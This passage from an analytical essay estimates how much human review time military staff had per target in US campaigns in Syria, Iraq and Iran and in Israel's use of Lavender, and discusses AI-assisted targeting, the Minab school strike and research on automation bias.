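The guess about strikes makes the result too low, but other assumptions make it too high. The calculation counts as review the time Talon Anvil's staff spent finding targets, watching drone video and guiding aircraft. It also ignores the candidates they rejected. Still, a cell with 8 person-hours per strike should have been able to spend half an hour checking who was in a building, at least when nobody was under fire.

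Four officials who had dealt with Talon Anvil on hundreds of strikes told the *Times* that it often sidestepped the procedures meant to protect civilians and attacked on little evidence. Some pilots refused to drop bombs on questionable targets. Air Force intelligence analysts sometimes argued with the cell over whether the people on the screen were fighters or children.

According to the officials, Talon Anvil avoided the slower checks by calling numerous strikes self-defence, even when the targets were far from any fighting. Self-defence strikes had less stringent procedures because troops under attack can't wait. The label takes seconds to apply and removes most of the required review, so the cell's available hours no longer mattered.

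The officials making the accusations are anonymous, and they say that the vast majority of the targets were fighters. Several current and former senior special operations officers deny a widespread pattern of carelessness. But Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser who helped write a 2018 study of civilian casualties, spoke on the record. He said that the rate of civilian casualties in Syria rose significantly in each year that Talon Anvil operated, and that it was ten times the rate in similar operations in Afghanistan. Denser cities and a different enemy could account for some of that gap, but Lewis thought the rate was much higher than he would expect from an American unit.

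The staffing figures can't settle who is right, but they do show that the cell had enough people to check its targets on an ordinary day. They also show that a high average review time per target is not evidence of careful review. The Pentagon files support the same conclusion about the wider campaign. Khan found cases in which staff had watched only seconds of video before a strike, and others in which civilians died in strikes planned well in advance.

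### February 2024

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, more than twice the coalition's old daily average. The strikes were retaliation for a drone attack that had killed three American soldiers in Jordan five days earlier. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg later that month that computer vision software, which was part of Maven, had helped to narrow down the targets.

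Five days contain 7,200 minutes, so each review position that Central Command staffed around the clock could have provided about 85 minutes of review per target. Ten positions would have provided about 14 hours. The number of positions isn't publicly known, even roughly, and the work may have begun long before the attack in Jordan, since the United States had been watching armed groups in Iraq and Syria for years.

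Because Maven was used to "narrow" the targets, review time also depends on how many candidates its users started with, and that number is missing too. If they started with 100, reviewers had nearly as much time for each candidate as for each target struck. With 2,000, they had about a twenty-fourth as much, unless the software discarded most of the candidates before anyone looked. A usable estimate would need the number of candidates that reached a person, and the number of analysts, lawyers and approving officers who worked on them during those five days. Central Command has published none of these figures.

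## Iran in 2026: targets reviewed before the war

Dividing a day's working time by the number of targets struck that day assumes that staff review each target on the day the force strikes it. In the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, most targets were probably on a list before the day of the attack. Allowing for this can change the estimated review time by a factor of 20.

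US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Pentagon officials quoted by The Washington Times (2026). That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds. This figure measures the pace of strikes, not the time spent reviewing each target. If staff had 50 targets under review at any moment, each could have stayed under review for 72 minutes at the same pace. The average is also not a typical gap between explosions, because the opening attack combined Tomahawk cruise missiles with more than 100 aircraft and must have hit many targets almost at once.

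The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that a three-star commander usually approves targets, so one person may have had to approve every target. Even then, that person was not necessarily limited to 86 seconds per target, because a commander can approve a list of planned targets weeks before a war.

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 2 March that the attack followed "months, and in some cases, years, of deliberate planning and refinement". The claim is believable because a former senior defence official told the Post that the United States had been developing targets for a war with Iran for decades. But Caine had an obvious reason to make the campaign sound careful, and planning covers much more than checking targets.

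### The official totals

US Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) says the campaign began at 1:15 a.m. on 28 February. A ceasefire halted it on 8 April, according to Rudaw. The two dates are 39 days apart, but The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* and other accounts put the campaign's length at 38 days.

| Date of the total | US targets struck | Average per day since the previous total |
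|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 12 March | about 6,000 | 455 |
| 28 March | more than 11,000 | 310 |
| 8 April | more than 13,000 | 180 |

The averages are new calculations from rounded totals, so the last one in particular could be off by a fair amount.

Other published totals disagree on the date or the unit. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports 13,000 targets after one month, when CENTCOM had counted just over 11,000. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* calls the 13,000 "airstrikes" rather than targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) gives a total of 13,500 strikes and links to a Reuters article from 20 March, more than a week before the official count of targets reached 11,000. Dating the 13,000 to one month instead of 38 days would raise the average for the whole campaign only from about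 340 targets a day to about 430.

Rudaw reported that Israel said it had struck over 4,000 targets in roughly the same period, but an Israeli official had already given the Post a figure of 3,400 by 11 March. Either Israel's strikes slowed sharply after that or the two totals measure different things.

The campaign did not end the fighting. American commanders were still ordering strikes on Iran in July, and the calculations below leave those out.

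### Correcting for earlier review

Caine said at a briefing on 8 April that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, according to LatestLY. That leaves about 9,000 planned targets, or 0.7 of the total.

CENTCOM has not published how many people reviewed targets, so the table shows how much time per target one review position could provide if staffed around the clock. It divides the 1,440 minutes in a day among only the targets that still needed a full review, excluding rejected candidates.

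| Share of targets reviewed earlier | Minutes per new target, first day (1,000 struck) | Minutes per new target, average day (342 struck) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.7 | 4.8 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 84 |

Multiplying these figures by the number of positions gives the total for a real staff. With 25 people reviewing at any moment, as in the invented force, the figures in the first-day column become 36 minutes, 2 hours and 12 hours.

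The top row assumes that every target is new, as does the image of the officer with 86 seconds. The middle row uses Caine's share for the whole campaign. The bottom row's share of 0.95 is a guess that probably suits the first day best, since few dynamic targets would have had time to appear. The estimated review time is 20 times longer in the bottom row than in the top row. Tripling the staff, tripling their review hours and halving the number of items would together increase it by a factor of only 18.

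Even the 0.7 may be too high, because staff may have added some of the planned targets after the war began. They can propose a target in the second week of a war and schedule the attack for the third. The Post reported that in March the United States was sending in extra analysts to vet targets as conditions changed. If staff added half of the 9,000 planned targets after the war began, the share reviewed before the war was only 0.35, and each position could supply 6.5 minutes per new target on an average day.

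The 4,000 dynamic targets come to 105 a day over 38 days, or 100 a day over 40. Either rate gives a strike interval of about 14 minutes across the whole force. If ten of these targets were under review at once, each could have had 2 hours and 20 minutes, though a mobile missile launcher might have moved by then. Caine said that US forces "immediately addressed" these targets, which suggests that urgency limited the review more than staffing did.

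### How much work came before the war

The larger figures in the table mean only that wartime reviewers had fewer targets to review, not that the average target received a longer review.

The one clue to how much time went into prewar work on targets is a vague statement by the Israel Defense Forces, reported by the Post, that the United States and Israel spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building target lists. If that means 2,000 to 9,000 person-hours, and all of it went to the 9,000 planned American targets, the average is 13 minutes to an hour per target. If it went only to the 1,000 targets that the United States struck on the first day and the 500 that Israel announced, the average is 1.3 to 6 hours. The statement may leave out decades of earlier American work, so these figures could be far too low. But even years of planning can leave very little time for each target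 when the list has thousands of entries.

Rechecking an old target should take less time than developing it from scratch. If a recheck takes one person-hour, the hypothetical force, with 600 person-hours of review a day, could recheck 1,000 first-day targets in less than two days and all 9,000 planned targets in 15. The United States chose when to start the war and had spent weeks preparing for it, so the pace of the first day is a poor excuse for failing to recheck a target that US forces struck that morning.

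### The school in Minab

A review done years before the war is useful only if it is still correct. In the first hours of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, while Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The Post, citing the *New York Times*, reported that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault. The US has officially acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) base.

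The school building had once been part of that base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International showing that a wall went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Post's analysis found the wall in place by 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area on Google Earth by 2017. Human Rights Watch (2026) relays a report that CENTCOM officers created the coordinates for the strike from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The target record therefore did not reflect a change that had been visible in satellite images for about ten years.

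In July 2026, twenty-five U.S. senators wrote to the Pentagon about press reports on the unpublished investigation. According to those reports, an analyst recorded as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff then reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. Kaine (2026), one of the senators, wrote in a separate letter that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target.

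If these reports are right, the Minab strike did not result from a complete absence of review. Each revalidation took time, and an outsider who knew the hours would have counted them as evidence that the target was valid. But those hours did no good if the reviewers confirmed an old record without looking at a recent image or finding their colleague's note.

Time pressure seems to have mattered at a later step. Common Dreams relays a CNN report in which three sources said senior commanders had been warned that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Cohen adds in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. So any shortage of time that mattered came before the first missile, not in the 86 seconds between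 targets.

The public still has no official account to compare with these anonymous ones. Investigators submitted a report to CENTCOM in April, but the Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. As of early July, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. A US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that review. The early accounts conflict on what planners believed they were hitting. One source told the Post that the target list identified the building as a factory, and another knew only of an arms depot in the same area.

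It is also unclear whether AI contributed. The Post reports that Maven suggested and ranked targets while the United States was planning the campaign, and O'Connor cites reports that blame the strike partly on over-reliance on AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relies on sources who reject that explanation. The former senior defence official told the Post they would have been surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. An outdated record, a note in the wrong system and an ignored warning could together have caused this strike without any AI. But software could have made such errors more likely by helping commanders use many old records quickly. A person familiar with the targeting process told the Post that the volume of targets may have overwhelmed the analysts who were supposed to update them.

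CENTCOM has since tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir also changed Maven so it can flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence, though it still can't correct the main database. If staff now recheck every planned target shortly before a strike, outsiders should include that work in the wartime estimate, even for targets listed years earlier.

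### The claim about a tenth of the analysts

A reliable count of analysts would allow a proper estimate for the first day. The Slop, a little-known news site, appears to offer something close to one. It reports, without naming a source, that the opening pace needed only 10 per cent of the analysts that comparable operations once required.

The claim probably started with Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who had run Maven's development for the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. He was the source of the similar figure in The Economist, and had taken it from a classified study and mentioned it on a podcast. That study was about planning an operation the size of the Iraq war, not how many people checked targets in Iran. The claim may instead have come from a Bloomberg TV interview with Palantir's Shyam Sankar. According to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran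 War*, he said US forces had more than doubled their daily strikes with significantly fewer analysts, but the article gives no percentage.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a demonstration several years ago in which 20 people from the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Ynet's *The first AI war* cites The Times of London for the 2,000 and then states that the current operation in Iran needed just 20. The figure of 20 seems to come from the demonstration rather than from wartime staffing.

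These claims cannot support an estimate of review time. Working 12 hours each, 200 people (a tenth of 2,000) could have supplied 2.4 person-hours for each first-day target, while 20 people could have supplied 14 person-minutes, a tenth as much. Neither staffing figure comes from a count of the people who worked on Iran. The Post's report that the US was adding analysts in March also makes a team of 20 hard to believe.

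### Fewer people working on civilian harm

The documented staffing changes concern a different group. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a strategy for reducing civilian harm that called for deeper planning before attacks, including live mapping of where civilians were. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told her that it would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the following year. Some of them had worked on the programme and may overrate it, but this kind of map could have revealed a school with its own entrance and playground.

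Allam also reports that the administration lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force. This could have given each approving officer more time per target, since more officers could share the decisions, but it would also have removed a check by someone more senior.

Zhang (2026) reported in July, in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, that CENTCOM's own civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. Ten people working 12 hours a day and dividing all the targets among themselves would have had 21 minutes for each target on an average day of the campaign. One person working the same hours would have had about two minutes, or 43 seconds on the first day. The team probably never looked at every target, and its work on maps or procedures could have protected civilians without adding time to any review.

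No comparable figure for military lawyers is public, so Elliott's calculation for Gaza can't be repeated for Iran. The 25 senators asked whether the Pentagon had enough targeting staff for a war of this size. They set a deadline of 20 July for the full investigation, which might have helped answer that question, but the Pentagon had still not published it four months later.

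## Rates that officers and armies state themselves

Officers and armies occasionally state how fast they work through targets. An outsider can check the earlier estimates by multiplying a stated time per target by the number of targets, then comparing the hours of work the force would have needed with the staff it had. The conversions below are new calculations unless the text names a source.

The stated times are far shorter than the ceilings for Gaza, Iraq and Syria. Both can be right, because a stated time usually covers only one step of the review.

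### Eighty targets an hour

In 2024 a US targeting officer told Bloomberg that he could sign off on up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes.

It is unclear what "signing off" covered. In American doctrine a commander decides whether to attack, so a targeting officer's signature is probably an earlier step. It could mean only agreeing that the software has identified the object on the screen correctly. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews a history of Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson and quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media (2026), also citing Manson, describes an artillery targeter who clicked "accept" in the same way and could see little about why the software had flagged each target. The targeter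 is probably the same officer who gave Bloomberg the figure of 80.

At the slower rate, without Maven, the officer had two minutes for each target. Nobody could find a building, check the intelligence on it and estimate civilian harm by hand in that time, so the officer must have been taking a last look at other people's work, which the software then shortened.

"Up to 80" is also a peak rate that few people could sustain for a whole shift. An officer who did would need 12.5 hours to sign off the 1,000 targets that the United States struck on the first day in Iran. Three officers working at half that rate would need a little over eight hours. An army could therefore strike at that pace with few people signing off targets.

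Software can also remove whole steps. Manson told Justin Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that the people building the Maven Smart System counted six points in their decision cycle where a human was involved. With the software, computers were replacing people at three of these points, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. (Her reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024.)

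Suppose each of the six steps once took two minutes, and the three that people still perform now take 45 seconds each. The human time per target would fall from 12 minutes to 2.25 minutes, more than a fivefold drop, but the officer at any one of those three steps would work only 2.7 times faster. His rate may therefore understate how much human attention the software removed.

### A thousand decisions an hour

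The US Army has a more ambitious goal. Its leaders want units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour on which targets to choose and which to dismiss, according to Probasco (2024) in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for the research centre CSET.

Probasco also describes a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps. If one such cell had to meet the goal alone, with everyone working, it would have 72 person-seconds for each decision. If it ran around the clock on 12-hour shifts, only ten people would be on duty at a time, leaving 36 person-seconds for each decision. But the goal is for "firing units" in the plural, so several cells might share the 1,000 decisions and have more time for each.

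The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour includes dismissals, so it does not mean 1,000 attacks. Quick dismissals would leave more time for the difficult cases. If the 20 people dismissed 800 candidates in 20 person-seconds each, they would have 4 minutes and 40 seconds of one person's time for each of the other 200.

The goal is roughly in line with the officer's stated rate. At 80 decisions an hour each, making 1,000 decisions in an hour would take 12.5 officers, or nearly two-thirds of a 20-person cell. The rest of the cell would have to do everything else, including any estimate of civilian harm that the software did not produce.

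Actual output in Ukraine was much lower. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to find possible targets and passed their locations to the Ukrainians. It shared 70 on some days and 267 on its record day, according to Kraus. The Army's hourly goal is nearly four times that daily record. This comparison somewhat understates the corps's work, because its counts leave out the possible targets it dismissed. They also don't reflect any time the Ukrainians spent deciding whether to attack.

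### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco reports that the corps's 20-person cell, using Maven, matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. If both cells handled the same number of targets in the same number of hours, staff time per target fell by 99 per cent.

The corps achieved this in exercises. Its Scarlet Dragon series begins with simple simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets. CSET's researchers interviewed people involved in the programme between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. They considered it inappropriate to publish details of how the system is used, and the comparison includes no number of targets, number of hours or error rate. Exercises can show how quickly staff move a target from one step to the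 next, but they are probably a poorer guide to how long staff would debate whether to strike a building that might have a family inside.

Later accounts give different dates. CSIS places the result in the exercises of 2023 and 2024, while *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) dates the 20-person team to 2022. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, said it had happened "recently". He also said the team could "match and even exceed" the 2003 cell, according to the agency's transcript, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025).

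The two headcounts may not cover the same jobs either. A cell can benefit from staff who work elsewhere, so the 2,000 may include people outside the cell. Whitworth dropped this distinction and said the 2003 cell "had" more than 2,000 people.

The modern figure omits some of the people who make the work possible. At least 21 software companies helped develop Maven for the exercises. Manson recounts in Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026) that early in the Ukraine war, American staff called Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms and had them retrained overnight. The engineers did not review targets, but their software did work that analysts would otherwise have had to do.

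The staffing comparison also depends on the kind of attack, since the corps in the exercise was directing artillery and missiles. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call the planning cycle for air attacks "significantly more complex", with 72 hours of lead time to arrange aircraft and crews, and they present staff savings there as a possible future benefit of AI. Many of the 2,000 people in 2003 were probably supporting air attacks, in which case the 20 people in the exercise were not replacing all of them.

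A remark by Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, helps to test the claim. He said in March 2026, as CSIS reports, that before this kind of software people spent about 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. Applied to the 2003 cell, this gives a rough estimate:

1. Three per cent of 2,000 people's time is the equivalent of 60 people doing nothing but analysis.
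2. If software gathered all the data, 60 people could analyse as many targets as before and spend just as long on each.
3. A cell of 20 could supply only a third of that time.

So software could in principle have replaced 1,940 of the 2,000 without shortening the analysis of any target. Cutting another 40 would shorten the analysis, unless the two cells did different work. Cukor's percentages are rough and he was not describing the 2003 cell, but they suggest that most of a very large staff cut could be harmless and the last part might not be.

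### From 55 targets a day to 5,000

In 2025 the US Army told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, that it had used AI to identify 55 targets a day on a recent deployment. It said "advanced artificial intelligence tools in the future" could raise this to 5,000 a day. These figures come from a 404 Media article quoted in Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'* (2025).

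A year later, the same large number was reported as something the software could already do. According to GZERO Media, Manson says that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. CSIS cites an anonymous NGA official in her book who credits computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. Dividing 5,000 by both increases would put the starting rate at about 100 targets a day.

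Maven may have improved that much in a year, or a hoped-for number may gradually have come to be described as current. In either case, "process" need not mean "approve". Manson told Bateman that the language models were speeding up the steps that lead to a quick decision, not finding the targets in Iran through computer vision.

No force has published a count of 5,000 approvals in a day. Harper reports that the Pentagon's AI chief credits Maven with helping US forces in Iran. Those forces struck an average of 342 targets a day, or 7 per cent of 5,000. Either the system ran far below its stated capacity, or US forces never struck most of the targets it processed.

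Signing off 5,000 targets a day would take few officers. At 80 targets an hour, it takes 62.5 officer-hours, or six officers working 12-hour shifts. At the older rate of 30 an hour, it takes 167 officer-hours, or 14 officers. An army that can strike thousands of targets can find eight more officers, so the faster sign-off isn't what makes 5,000 a day possible. A longer check at any stage would be much harder to staff. If a lawyer spent ten minutes on each target, the army would need 70 lawyers working 12 hours a day on nothing else.

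The table converts the stated rates into working time for a 20-person cell that runs around the clock on 12-hour shifts. Every row uses the same staff size only to make the rates easier to compare. No source reports that a cell of this size achieved any of them.

| Stated rate | What the source counts | Working time per item |
|---|---|---|
| 55 a day | Targets the Army identified with AI | 4.4 person-hours |
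| 70 a day | Possible targets shared with Ukraine on some days | 3.4 person-hours |
| 267 a day | Possible targets shared with Ukraine on the record day | 54 person-minutes |
| 1,000 a day | Targets Maven could process before language models | 14 person-minutes |
| 5,000 a day | Targets Maven could process with language models | 2.9 person-minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | Decisions in the Army's goal, including dismissals | 36 person-seconds |

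The top three rows show rates that the Army says it reached, which leave about an hour or more per item. The bottom three show capacities and a goal. Much of the alarm about seconds per target comes from figures like those in the bottom rows, though the officer who reported 45 seconds per target was describing his own work.

### Running the estimate backwards on Lavender

For Lavender, the Israeli system that scores how likely individuals are to be militants, outsiders have a stated review time and a number of people but no count of reviewers. +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza, and that one source spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack. Multiplying the two gives the work involved:

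1. 37,000 people at 20 seconds each is 740,000 seconds.
2. That is about 206 hours.
3. One person working 12 hours a day could finish in 17 days.

In the same 17 days, ten people could have spent more than three minutes on each name, and 100 people could have spent 33 minutes. Israel's targeting directorate had hundreds of staff, so a shortage of reviewers alone could not have forced anyone to stop after 20 seconds.

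A man may stay in a known place for only a short time, which could explain some of the haste. But whether he belongs to an armed group does not depend on where he is that evening, so staff could have checked that in advance for anyone already on the list.

The multiplication assumes one check per marked person. Israel did not attack everyone Lavender marked, and some people may have needed several checks because an attack failed or they moved. If officers checked only the people they were about to attack, the total could be well under 206 hours, which would make a shortage of reviewers an even less likely explanation. If other people made longer checks before the 20-second one, the total review time was higher and this source's figure covers only the last step.

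The IDF denies that Lavender is a list of people eligible for attack. If the denial is accurate, the 37,000 are entries in an intelligence database, and multiplying that number by an approval time is meaningless.

### Which statements deserve the most weight

The statements differ a good deal in quality. The table ranks them from strongest to weakest.

| Kind of evidence | Example | Main weakness |
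|---|---|---|
| Logs of each review | None public | An open file does not prove that anyone was reading it |
| Rates an army reports officially | 55 targets a day | The army chooses what to count |
| Named officers | Cukor's 97 and 3 per cent | Often rough, and the speaker may have a stake in the software |
| Anonymous testimony | 20 seconds per target | Outsiders cannot check who is speaking or how typical the case is |
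| Goals | 1,000 decisions an hour | Nobody may ever have done it |

Maven may hold such logs. According to Hendrix, Manson said she had been told that the software tags every piece of data so that investigators could trace a decision afterwards. Manson also said that the military would have to disclose how long each decision takes for anyone to judge whether it vets them adequately.

The ranking has exceptions, since anonymous reviewers who describe their own work can be more informative than an admiral who repeats someone else's figure. Whitworth is a named official speaking on the record, but his remarks about the 20 people and the 1,000 decisions follow Probasco almost word for word. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports his speech, and CSIS quotes the passage from Probasco. These accounts all seem to go back to one assessment, though an outsider could easily take them for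 separate confirmations.

Some official figures measure something other than human work. Whitworth said that the delay in his agency's AI models, which is computer time, had fallen by 80 per cent in a year. He also said that one unit had cut the time between detecting a target and attacking it from hours to minutes in an exercise. This is elapsed time, and most of the saving could have come from less waiting. In a March 2026 statement quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Admiral Cooper of Central Command wrote that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds, but he did not name the processes.

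Officials who promote the software want to show that it is fast, and insiders who criticise it want to show that the checks were hasty. Both groups therefore have a reason to mention the shortest times they know of, so their agreement that reviews take seconds is weaker evidence than it looks. Officials who defend the legality of the strikes have a reason to mention long reviews, but they have given hardly any times.

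## What time per target says about the quality of review

Officers describe approvals that take seconds, while the estimates for Gaza, Iraq and Syria leave hours of staff time per target. A very short review time can show that nobody read the evidence, but no amount of time can show that somebody read it carefully. The calculations below are new unless the text names a source.

### A one-sided test

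The test compares the ceiling estimate, the most time reviewers could have given each target on average, with the shortest time in which someone could open and read the evidence. If the ceiling is below that minimum, the reviewers cannot have read the evidence on every target. A ceiling above the minimum means they could have, but doesn't show whether they did.

Because the ceiling is an average, it also limits how many targets had a reader:

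largest possible share of targets read = ceiling ÷ minimum

If reviewers had at most 30 seconds per target on average and a file takes two minutes to read, they can have read at most a quarter of the files, and only if they approved the rest without opening them.

The time spent reviewing a target can be compared with the time a review requires only if both cover the same work. A 20-second approval leaves too little time to read a file, but an analyst may have spent a day on that file beforehand. An outsider could then conclude only that the approver relied on the analyst. To conclude that nobody read the file, the outsider needs the total time across every review stage.

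### How long a careful check takes

American military doctrine describes in detail how to develop targets and estimate civilian harm, but the public manuals set no standard time for either. Outsiders have to work out a minimum time from how long simpler tasks take.

In one such task, from an experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point had either ten or seven seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly, using a guide to three features of its wings and tail. Even in practice rounds with no time limit, they got 23 per cent of the aircraft wrong.

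Reading takes longer. Most adults read about 240 words a minute, so a one-page summary of 500 words takes about two minutes.

| Task | Time | What the time measures |
|---|---|---|
| Compare three features of an aircraft with a guide | 7 or 10 seconds | Limit set by the experiment |
| Decide whether an academic record is relevant to a review | about 1 minute | Logged working time |
| Read a 500-word summary once | about 2 minutes | Typical reading speed |
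| Produce a target in Israel's directorate, May 2021 | 24 to 60 person-hours | Staff time available, including searching |
| Prepare a deliberate target against Islamic State | 3 to 6 weeks, later 48 to 72 hours | Elapsed time, including waiting |
| Produce a target in Israel before the software | 60 to 120 officer-days | Mimran's figures for staff and output |

The times in the bottom three rows are too long to use as a minimum because they include finding the target or waiting for a drone. Two minutes is a deliberately low minimum that leaves no time to look at an image, check a date or ask a colleague.

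Even so, some of the reported times, such as 20 and 45 seconds, are too short for an officer to read a page about the target. The one person left on Central Command's civilian-harm team had at most 43 seconds per target on the first day of the Iran campaign, and so could have read a page on no more than 36 per cent of the targets.

Most of the other ceilings are far above two minutes. Elliott's ten Israeli lawyers had 17 minutes per target, and Talon Anvil, the American cell that officials accused of sidestepping its checks, had perhaps eight person-hours per strike. The test cannot show whether either group reviewed its targets properly.

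### The Cigna records

Actual review times rarely become public, but some did in health insurance. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, a large American insurer. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna's software compared the treatment on each claim with the patient's diagnosis and flagged any pair that was not on an approved list. A doctor then signed off the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off 50 took about ten seconds. Nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, the average time per claim, so the doctors did not review most of these claims individually.

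Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it was used for common, low-cost procedures, and that nobody was denied care because the review came after treatment. This reply defends the lack of individual review more than it disputes it. Patients sued in a federal court in California in July 2023, arguing that Cigna owed them a doctor's own judgement. In 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others go ahead.

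The records could support such a firm conclusion because they covered one known step and came from the company. For targeting, outsiders have either a stated time for one step, usually from a single person, or an average across a staff. Even with these times, the patients in the lawsuit still have to establish that Cigna's doctors had a duty to read each claim.

### Whether speed harms judgement

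Critics of fast targeting mostly accept that a person approves each target, but they doubt that the approval involves much thought. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told NPR in 2023 that faster targeting leaves reviewers less room for judgement. Mimran told NPR that analysts under pressure would be more inclined to accept the software's recommendations, whether or not they were correct.

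Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that speed, the number of targets and reliance on the software's summaries together lead reviewers to ratify results without questioning the underlying intelligence. They think the delays that software removes were useful because they gave staff time to doubt and verify.

War on the Rocks (2026) describes a problem that arises before the commander reviews any targets. If software has already filtered the list, the commander may never see the alternatives, and spending more time on the remaining options would not reveal them. This differs from the usual account of undue trust in a machine, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the software recommends it.

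In *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026), Matthew Fecteau, a US Army lieutenant colonel who works with AI, disputes the critics' account. He writes that analysts still verify the intelligence, lawyers still review it and commanders still decide, while the software sorts data that used to overwhelm them. His evidence is mainly army doctrine, which describes what staff should do and is weaker evidence of what they did in Iran. He also concedes that reviewers may increasingly confirm the software's reasoning when they should challenge it.

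A more hopeful version of this reply is that software takes over the searching and leaves people more time to judge. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that "in a perfect world" users could spend more of their time on choices such as compliance with the law of war.

Whether this happens depends on what the force does with the time it saves. If staff used to spend 3 per cent of their time on analysis, as Cukor said, software that did all the gathering would let the same people analyse about 33 times as many targets and spend just as long on each.

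*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives an illustration with a much larger increase. A human process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day, more than 180 times as many. If the same staff had to analyse them all, each target would get less than a fifth of the old analysis time, even with no time spent searching. The two sets of figures are rough and describe different armies, but they show that both sides can be right, because software can free nearly all of a staff's time and a commander can still ask for so many more targets that each gets less time than before.

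Shereshevsky worries that software could enormously increase destruction even if reviewers checked every target properly. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies used to leave many alone partly because they could not find or process them all. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that software removes that limit. He acknowledges that the argument is theoretical and leaves open whether armies without the software would have caused much less destruction.

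### What experiments have found

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's advice. If time pressure makes it much worse, a low time per target is a warning sign about the quality of review, even where the one-sided test is inconclusive. Few experiments on automation bias use soldiers, and even fewer also vary how much time the soldiers have to decide.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the study closest to real targeting. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military decision-support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference.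 Shereshevsky reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias.

This counts somewhat against the claim that soldiers approve whatever the machine suggests. But the experiments compared two sources of advice, and their main result is about willingness to approve a strike, not how many bad targets a tired reviewer would catch. One reader of Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, wondered whether the participants had behaved differently because researchers were watching. That seems quite possible, since reviewers in a real operation are under the opposite pressure, to approve strikes, if commanders want more targets.

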